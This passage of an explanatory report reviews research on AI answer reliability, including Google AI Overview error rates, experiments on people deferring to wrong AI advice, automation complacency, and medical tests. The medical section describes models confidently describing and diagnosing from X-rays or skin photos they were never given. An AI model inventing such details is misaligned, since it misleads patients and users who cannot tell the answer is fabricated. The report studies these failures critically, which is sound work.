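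Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Oumi sells a platform for building custom AI models, including models that detect unsupported claims, and its blog post about the study offers readers free credits. Google benefits when people trust its search page. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that Google's point about unrepresentative questions is "somewhat valid", but that outside evaluations are crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest.

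### How many wrong answers an hour?

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of these is about 51 million. The newspaper based its statement that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour on this calculation, which assumes that every search produces an Overview.

Many searches don't produce an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half do, which gives about 616 million wrong answers a day. Two studies measured lower shares overall. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found Overviews on 18% of searches by a panel of US adults in March 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found them on 13.7% of trending queries in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

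| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 26 million |
| 18% (US panel, 2025) | 9 million |
| 13.7% (trending queries, 2026) | 7 million |

The 9% is uncertain. SimpleQA includes only questions that an older OpenAI model had gotten wrong, so the error rate on easier searches is probably lower. But every SimpleQA question has one undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, and many real searches are harder because they have no such answer. For example, when Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the Overview's answer was that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death.

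The total also doesn't show how much harm Overviews do. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the study doesn't compare them with ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes. If people choosing among ten links would be wrong 12% of the time, Overviews with a 9% error rate would mislead fewer people, even though millions of Overviews would still be wrong every hour.

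### Trending searches and health questions

Xu and colleagues used questions that people were really asking. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had the model Grok 4.1 Fast compare each claim with the cited pages. People who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. Most of these claims appeared on none of the pages, but 2.7% of all claims were contradicted by a cited page. The 11% may be too high, because the researchers did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5%.

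Oumi found that 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Its questions were harder, and it checked claims only against the passages that the links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. The results for whole Overviews were closer. Xu and colleagues found that 42% had support for every claim, compared with 44% of the correct answers in Oumi's February data. Overviews in the larger study contained about 13 claims on average, and one unsupported claim was enough for an Overview to fail. Many of the 56% of correct answers that failed in Oumi's data may therefore have had sources that supported the main point but not a detail, so the figure doesn't mean that their links were useless.

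Health questions produced worse results in September 2026. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google, many of them long and detailed, and got an Overview for 96.4%. They checked the claims with a public version of Oumi's model, HallOumi, and also had people judge 100 statements. The people rated 67 of these as supported, compared with 54 for HallOumi. This partly supports Google's complaint about AI judges, although Oumi had used a newer version of the model. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the cited statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Another 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One Overview's advice to a parent was to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

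Overviews whose sources better supported their claims scored no higher on criteria written by physicians, and those that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves, or that the system may write an answer first and then look for matching sources. Either way, the links would not show where the answer came from. Of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out, which checking the claims in an answer can't reveal. The similar scores therefore don't mean that a supported claim is no more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

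### Journalists as judges

The European Broadcasting Union worked with the BBC and other public broadcasters, 22 organisations in 18 countries, on an earlier study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It avoided the problem of AI judges by having the broadcasters' journalists assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers. According to Library Learning Space, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

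These percentages aren't comparable with Oumi's, because the journalists tested chatbots rather than Overviews and applied broader criteria. But sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems in both studies, and in the journalists' study people judged the answers. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they compete with the assistants for audiences and want stricter rules for AI companies.

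The results were somewhat better than in a BBC test published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gave the October 2025 figures.

### How often readers open the sources

Poor grounding directly affects only readers who look at the sources, and few do. Chapekis and colleagues recorded a month of browsing by 900 US adults and found that only 1% of visits to a search page with an Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for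 the length and form of the query. The study could not prove that Overviews caused the differences, but a field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite also found fewer clicks.

The 1% figure covers only the first three cited sources, and the data are from March 2025. People report checking more often than that. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. But ChatGPT is a different product, and people may remember the times they clicked better than the times they didn't.

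Leaving without a click can also mean that the reader found what they wanted, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a search engine that lowered a click-based measure while predicted good abandonment improved. But readers can be satisfied with a wrong answer, as someone looking for the opening year of the Marley museum could have been with 1987.

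The click data suggest that fewer errors went undetected after the upgrade, despite the fall in grounding. If readers open the sources equally often for right and wrong answers, and always spot the error when they check a wrong one, they catch 1% of errors. Undetected errors would then have made up about 14.9% of all answers in October (15% × 0.99) and at most 9% in February, even if readers had caught none that month. The upgrade could have let more errors through only if readers had caught more than 40% of October's errors.

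So the average reader of an Overview was probably better off in February. The few who check the sources, such as a reporter confirming a date or a parent deciding whether to call a doctor, were worse off, and they may be the readers a mistake would harm most. Other readers may still notice an error without opening the sources. Punwasi saw that the Overview about Hulk Hogan was doubtful because a Daily Mail headline about the wrestler's death appeared just below it.

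## Experiments on how people use AI answers

People who read a search answer without opening its sources may be careless, or they may have learned that such answers are usually right. If a source is right 91% of the time and you would be right 60% of the time on your own, you will do better by copying every answer, even though you will copy all its mistakes. So relying on AI doesn't prove that people are under an illusion. To detect an illusion, researchers have to study cases in which relying on the AI is a mistake and ask whether people could have noticed.

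### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that the AI would get wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few texts online mention such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

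In Study 1a, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with recorded answers in Study 1b, where the figures were 44% and 3%.

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Half of them earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

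| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Among unpaid participants, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, so the AI must have led some people to give up an answer that they remembered or could have guessed. This is unusual. In earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

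The team predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the prediction supported it. In Study 2, payment had no significant effect on declining, with or without AI. Study 3 reminded people of the payment before every question and no longer asked about confidence. Payment then raised the share of declined questions by similar amounts, from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Among people with access to AI, payment also reduced the number of questions on which they consulted it from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised the share they got right from 11% to 16%.

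In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, much as an AI Overview does. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the questions when the AI's answers were on the screen and 35% when they weren't. Paid participants declined 7% and 39%.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering pays if you are more than 50% sure. Paid participants had an average confidence of about 38 without AI and 74 with it, so those with AI may have kept the same threshold and answered because they thought they were probably right. Their mistake was to believe the AI. They lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, while paid participants without AI lost 8 cents and anyone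 who declined every question lost nothing.

### The same questions with a stronger model

In July 2026 the team put the six questions to three stronger models. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong but answered most of the others correctly. By the study's answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five of the six. A participant who copied either of them would have scored 83%, about three times the score of people without AI, and a confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low.

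Participants never learned which model they were using, and many had presumably used better ones. They behaved as if this assistant were about as good, which was a reasonable guess but wrong. People can make the same mistake outside the laboratory, when a good chatbot gets an obscure question or a company puts a cheaper model behind a familiar interface. But the experiments don't show that people with a leading chatbot get more questions wrong than people without one.

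Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of having an answer available. They say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If people did, it would mostly be good judgment. The experiment supports a narrower finding, that people's confidence rose by 46 points even when the answer they were given was nearly always wrong, so their confidence was no guide to whether this source was reliable.

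### Right and wrong advice at random

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied an AI's accuracy without telling participants. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as distinct from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. In their first study, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

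About two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the AI was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

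These puzzles are a fairer test than the film questions because anyone could check the answer. If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball can't cost 10 cents, because the total would then be $1.20. Yet people who consulted the AI rejected only one in five of its wrong answers.

Access to the AI still helped on average. When half of the AI's answers were right and half were wrong, participants solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people behaved the same way at other accuracy levels, the AI would need to be right only about 36% of the time for access to help. So accepting its answers may have been better than ignoring them, though checking them would have been better still.

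Participants' confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, more than their accuracy did. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers, so they apparently didn't notice that their assistant was worse than other people's. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

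Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their measure can't always separate surrender from reasonable trust, since someone who expects ChatGPT to get simple arithmetic right will also follow its wrong answers. This limitation matters less here than it would for a question about rare diseases, because participants could check the arithmetic in a few seconds.

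In a second study, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Of these, 33% solved the one puzzle that everyone had to do without AI. Those who used the AI regularly solved 71% of the other puzzles on which it was right and 12% of those on which it was wrong. People in a hurry therefore have the most to gain from an accurate assistant, but they are also unlikely to correct its mistakes.

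### Payment, feedback and a look at the evidence

In the third study, with 450 participants, half earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80% in the other group. But they followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

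The study combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them worked. The film experiments offered payment without feedback and produced only small improvements, which suggests that the feedback mattered, although the tasks were very different. People learned from the feedback that this assistant made mistakes. Chatbot users rarely find out about mistakes unless an error causes trouble soon enough for them to trace it to the chatbot's answer.

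Responsibility may have a similar effect to payment. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) cites experiments that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, in which people who were held accountable for their accuracy checked an automated aid more often and made fewer errors.

People also do better when they have seen the evidence themselves. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos using an AI that was either helpful or deceptive. They typically accepted the deceptive AI's answers, but accuracy fell by only 9.4 percentage points with short videos and 5.1 with long ones among those who had properly watched the relevant parts. Participants decided for themselves how much to watch, so those who watched the relevant parts may have been more careful people in general.

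### Explanations that hide the model's doubts

Most users have neither feedback nor the original evidence, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

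The researchers used the same measure as Fu and colleagues, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the usual explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Most of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful therefore never reached the reader. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

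On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This result is weaker, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so a participant who knew roughly how accurate they usually were could still have guessed too high.

The team then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

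But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the cases where they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little about the subjects to do better, and a warning can't give them that knowledge. A warning would help a nurse who can look up the dose in a drug reference, because she would know which answers to check.

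Stated confidence does not always make people defer to an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI had low accuracy, people's judgments generally moved further from its verdict the more confident it was that someone was lying. They may have been reluctant to call someone a liar because an AI said so. People may therefore resist a chatbot's judgment of a person even if they accept its answers on other subjects, such as films.

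### How much checking is enough

Participants in these experiments let many errors through, but the experiments don't show whether people let more through as AI improves. The undetected error rate is u = e(1 − c), where e is the AI's error rate and c is the chance that a person catches each error. When e falls, c may fall too. Some decline in checking is sensible, and Lijo (2026) works out how much in *Counting the Bandages*.

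Suppose that an error in an AI's draft takes k minutes to find on average, and that the search is equally likely to succeed in any given minute. After V minutes of checking, the undetected error rate is

u = e × exp(−V/k)

A further minute of checking lowers u by about u/k. If missing an error costs D minutes more than repairing it, that minute of checking saves uD/k minutes later. It is worth spending as long as uD/k is greater than 1, so a sensible checker stops when

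u = k/D

The error rate e doesn't appear in this result. As long as checking is worthwhile at all, someone who judges the AI's accuracy correctly will let errors through in the same share of drafts whether the AI is poor or better. They will just spend less time checking the better one. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. D is then 590 minutes, and k/D is about 0.85%.

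| AI's error rate | Time spent checking | Share of errors caught | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The share of errors caught in this table falls from 92% to 58% and then to zero, although nobody is making a mistake by checking less. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI." On these figures, that is true only when the error rate is below 0.85%. At higher error rates, a better AI is useful because it shortens the check.

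The harm comes from misjudging how often the AI errs. If it errs in 10% of drafts and the user believes it errs in 1%, the user checks for less than a minute and misses errors in about 8.5% of drafts. The user seems to save about 12 minutes per draft, but once the missed errors are counted, the result is a loss of 33.5 minutes.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written company briefs, each with nine figures. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but the film experiments show how far people can misjudge an AI. Unpaid participants in Study 2 had a confidence of 76 but got only 10% of the answers right.

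### Rare failures

Research on people who supervise machines suggests that errors are harder to find when they are rare, whereas Lijo's model assumes that they are equally easy to find however common they are. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring the system and taking over from it. People tend to monitor badly when the system hardly ever fails, and are then unprepared to take over.

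Psychologists call this automation complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally agree that it occurs when someone monitors an automated system less than they should and failures follow. It affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

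In a recent driving study, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took several drives with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. Nineteen intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were driving too fast, and two hit an obstacle. A bad experience may not keep people alert for long. In another study, *How Can I Trust You?*, trust fell after the automation failed but was already rising again 10 seconds after the second failure ended.

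People also easily miss rare targets when they are looking for them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) had people label images and varied how many of the images showed the target. In one study, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images showed one. Combining several people's votes made this worse, because most voters missed the typical target. A second reader is therefore a weak safeguard against errors that readers tend to overlook.

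*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Supervisors have less reason to check the AI's work if each check is less likely to find an error.

However, the damage is limited because people can't miss more errors than the AI makes. The risk is greatest where people still catch most errors, because they would miss many more if they stopped checking.

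### Recruiters with a better and a worse assistant

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua directly tested whether a more accurate AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from their scores on an international test. One group worked alone. The other three received recommendations from specialised prediction algorithms, not chatbots. He told one group that its algorithm was right in about 75% of cases, another about 85%, and the third more than 99%. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision.

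Recruiters followed the 75% algorithm on 53% of the applications, the 85% one on 74% and the near-perfect one on 85%. They spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, 30 seconds with the 75% algorithm and about 19 with either of the others. So the main effect was that the worst algorithm made people work harder, while the better ones hardly reduced effort compared with having no AI.

Recruiters' final decisions were right 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the algorithm that was 75% accurate, and 74% with the one that was 85% accurate. The more accurate algorithm therefore did not lead to better decisions than the less accurate one. Recruiters with the less accurate algorithm scored higher on a 10-point scale that also took their confidence into account, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

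Dell'Acqua had predicted such a result with a formal model in which people stop making an effort while the AI still makes mistakes. The model assumes that a person who makes the effort always decides correctly, but recruiters working on their own were right only 72% of the time.

The published rates allow a rough calculation of how many of the algorithm's errors the recruiters let through. A decision is right if the recruiter follows a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one. If F is the share of recommendations followed and A the share of decisions that were right, then A = (F − u) + (e − u), which gives

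u = (F + e − A)/2

| Share of all decisions | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm wrong (e) | 25% | 15% |
| Recruiter followed a wrong recommendation (u) | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Recruiter rejected a correct recommendation | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 24.6% | 25.6% |

Taken at face value, the published rates show checking falling faster than errors. The better algorithm made two-fifths fewer errors, but about five times as many got past the recruiters. The rates also imply that recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker algorithm's errors, which is hard to believe because Dell'Acqua had told them that these errors concerned close calls. An inaccuracy of a few points in any of the rates would considerably change the estimate of how many of the weaker algorithm's errors the recruiters missed.

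The table also shows that most wrong decisions came from rejecting good advice, not from accepting bad advice. In *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), the economist Jason Collins points out that the 85% algorithm would have done better without the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to 74%. Recruiters also rejected about 15% of the near-perfect algorithm's recommendations, nearly always wrongly, and the more experienced recruiters did worse with it than the less experienced ones.

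Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate. The instructions differed in several words as well as in the percentage (the algorithm had made "some mistakes" in one version and "a few mistakes" in the other), so it isn't clear which change recruiters responded to. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

There is fairly strong evidence that people check less when they believe a system is more accurate, but only weak evidence that their checking falls faster than the system's errors do. The weaker evidence comes mostly from one experiment with algorithms that made far more mistakes than today's leading chatbots make on many tasks. Testing this at higher accuracy would take a large study, because errors would be rare. If 100 people were each shown 50 answers from an AI that was right 99% of the time, they would see only about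 50 errors in total.

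## Medicine: exam scores, patients and doctors' skills

Language models score highly on medical exams, and many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek care. A model that does well on exams helps them only if it can also manage without the neat description and five answer options that an exam question provides, and if the person asking can use the answer.

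### Picture questions without the pictures

Some exam questions combine a short description of a patient with an image, such as an X-ray or a photo of a rash. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered such questions to find out what six models relied on. The table shows how the changes affected GPT-5 on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine. Guessing would score about 20%.

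| Change to the questions | Number of questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image where the answer depends on it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, image missing | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all four wrong options, image missing | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Replace all four wrong options, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
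| Swap the image for one that fits another option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Without images, GPT-5's score fell 13 points on the full set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from another journal, JAMA. Clinicians who reviewed the tests judged that the text was enough to answer most of the JAMA questions, so a good doctor might have done as well without the images. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

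The 175 questions are more revealing because clinicians had agreed that they couldn't be answered without the image. Some asked for little more than the diagnosis. Without the image, GPT-5 still chose the right option nearly twice as often as it would have by guessing, and it seems to have used the answer options to do so. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, its score fell to the guessing rate. The model may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together in such lists, or remembered some of the lists, since many of the questions are online. With the image, the same replacement made the questions easier, because the unrelated answers didn't fit the picture.

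A cautious model would have declined to answer these questions without the images. GPT-5 could have done so by choosing "Unknown" when that replaced one of the wrong options, but its score without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, as if it had one fewer plausible answer to consider. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without images, which would have been the best response on a hospital ward, but it therefore got only 3.4% right, the lowest score on this test. However, the prompt told the models to reply only with an option, so the others may have guessed because they were following instructions.

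Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but shuffling the answer options had less dramatic effects. Without the image, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right after shuffling, and o4-mini's score did not change. With the image, GPT-5 got 8 more right. There is no reason to expect shuffling to help, so some of the variation in both directions is probably chance.

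In the last test, the researchers swapped the image so that a different option became correct. A model that ignored the picture would have kept its old answer. GPT-5 chose the new answer about half of the time, so it was using the images, but less dependably than its original score of 83% suggested. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Still, this test matters most for patients, because a scan is most valuable when it contradicts what the symptoms suggest. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia because a fever and a cough with phlegm usually go with it. Such a model would be right about most of these patients but would misdiagnose one whose X-ray showed a tumour.

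Contradictory details can also make a model abandon a right answer, much as Plato's Socrates said that true opinions slip away unless they are tied down. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a test with 40 cases containing such details. GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment in 5 of them, while Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max kept theirs. All four models remained equally good at recognising the most urgent problem.

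### Scans that nobody uploaded

Models often describe images they haven't been given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

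The team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart trace, tissue slide or skin photo that did not exist. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need immediate action. If a patient's photo failed to upload, the model could therefore diagnose skin cancer, and nothing in its answer would show that it had seen no photo.

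*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the fault to the training data, which contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so models never learn to decline them. If the text of the questions predicts the answers almost as well as text and image together, a model that ignores images does almost as well in training as one that uses them, and more data of the same kind won't change that. Pictures also get into collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the images that models invent show something noteworthy too. Across ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

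Asadi and colleagues then ran six standard tests of image and video understanding without the images. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six tests has only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% on such a test with images could keep 71% of that score by guessing at random.

A result from a chest X-ray test is harder to dismiss. The team trained a small text-only model on the test's public practice questions, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The comparison was unfair to the radiologists because they presumably hadn't practised on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source. But a hospital that bought the system with the highest score would have bought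 one that can't process X-rays. Like the second source on the hospital ward, the model had learned which answers go with which questions, but it would be useless to the hospital even if no new drug appeared.

To get a fairer measure, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was about three-quarters of the questions on each of three tests. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full test. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the method seems to overcorrect. It removes questions whose wording suggests the right answer and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong one. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

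Hospitals could also guard against mirages while a system is in use. Software can ask the model the same question with and without the image and flag the answer as suspect if the two replies match. Asadi and colleagues report that, in a companion study of heart images, a system with checks of this kind produced no mirages and was as accurate as before. The models inside it still had the fault, but the software compensated for their inability to detect it.

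### Where the right answer gets lost

Even when a model has the right answer, it still has to convey it to the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

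| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

A little under half of the control group named a relevant condition, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots.

Some of the loss happened because participants gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

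The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a detail and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is one way a person without medical training can improve their chance of catching an error.

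The result is less alarming for what people would do. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so many people would still have received bad advice even if communication had been perfect. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to read a long answer.

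Exam scores did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on standard medical exam questions about the same conditions, while people using them scored below 20% in the matching scenarios. Bean and colleagues also had another model play the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

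We would expect this problem from Edward Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information. A doctor asks for the relevant facts instead of waiting for the patient to supply them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. Exam questions leave out the work of taking a history, because someone has already done it and written down the results.

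### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three they tested. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with people and current models, and tests of newer models on their own have had mixed results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. When friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases usually became less urgent.

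*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) suggests that the exam-like format caused part of this failure. When five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, received messages written as a patient might write them, their score rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. However, a researcher who writes such a message knows which symptoms matter, and Bean's participants often didn't.

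An answer can also contain the right step but bury it. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a reply to a dizzy user that leaves the one thing needed at that moment, a question for the user, until the end.

Users with some medical knowledge benefit much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Students probably know better than the public which details to give the model and which of its suggestions make sense. But medical training doesn't fully protect users from a model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to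 false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors used a model for questions about skin conditions, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

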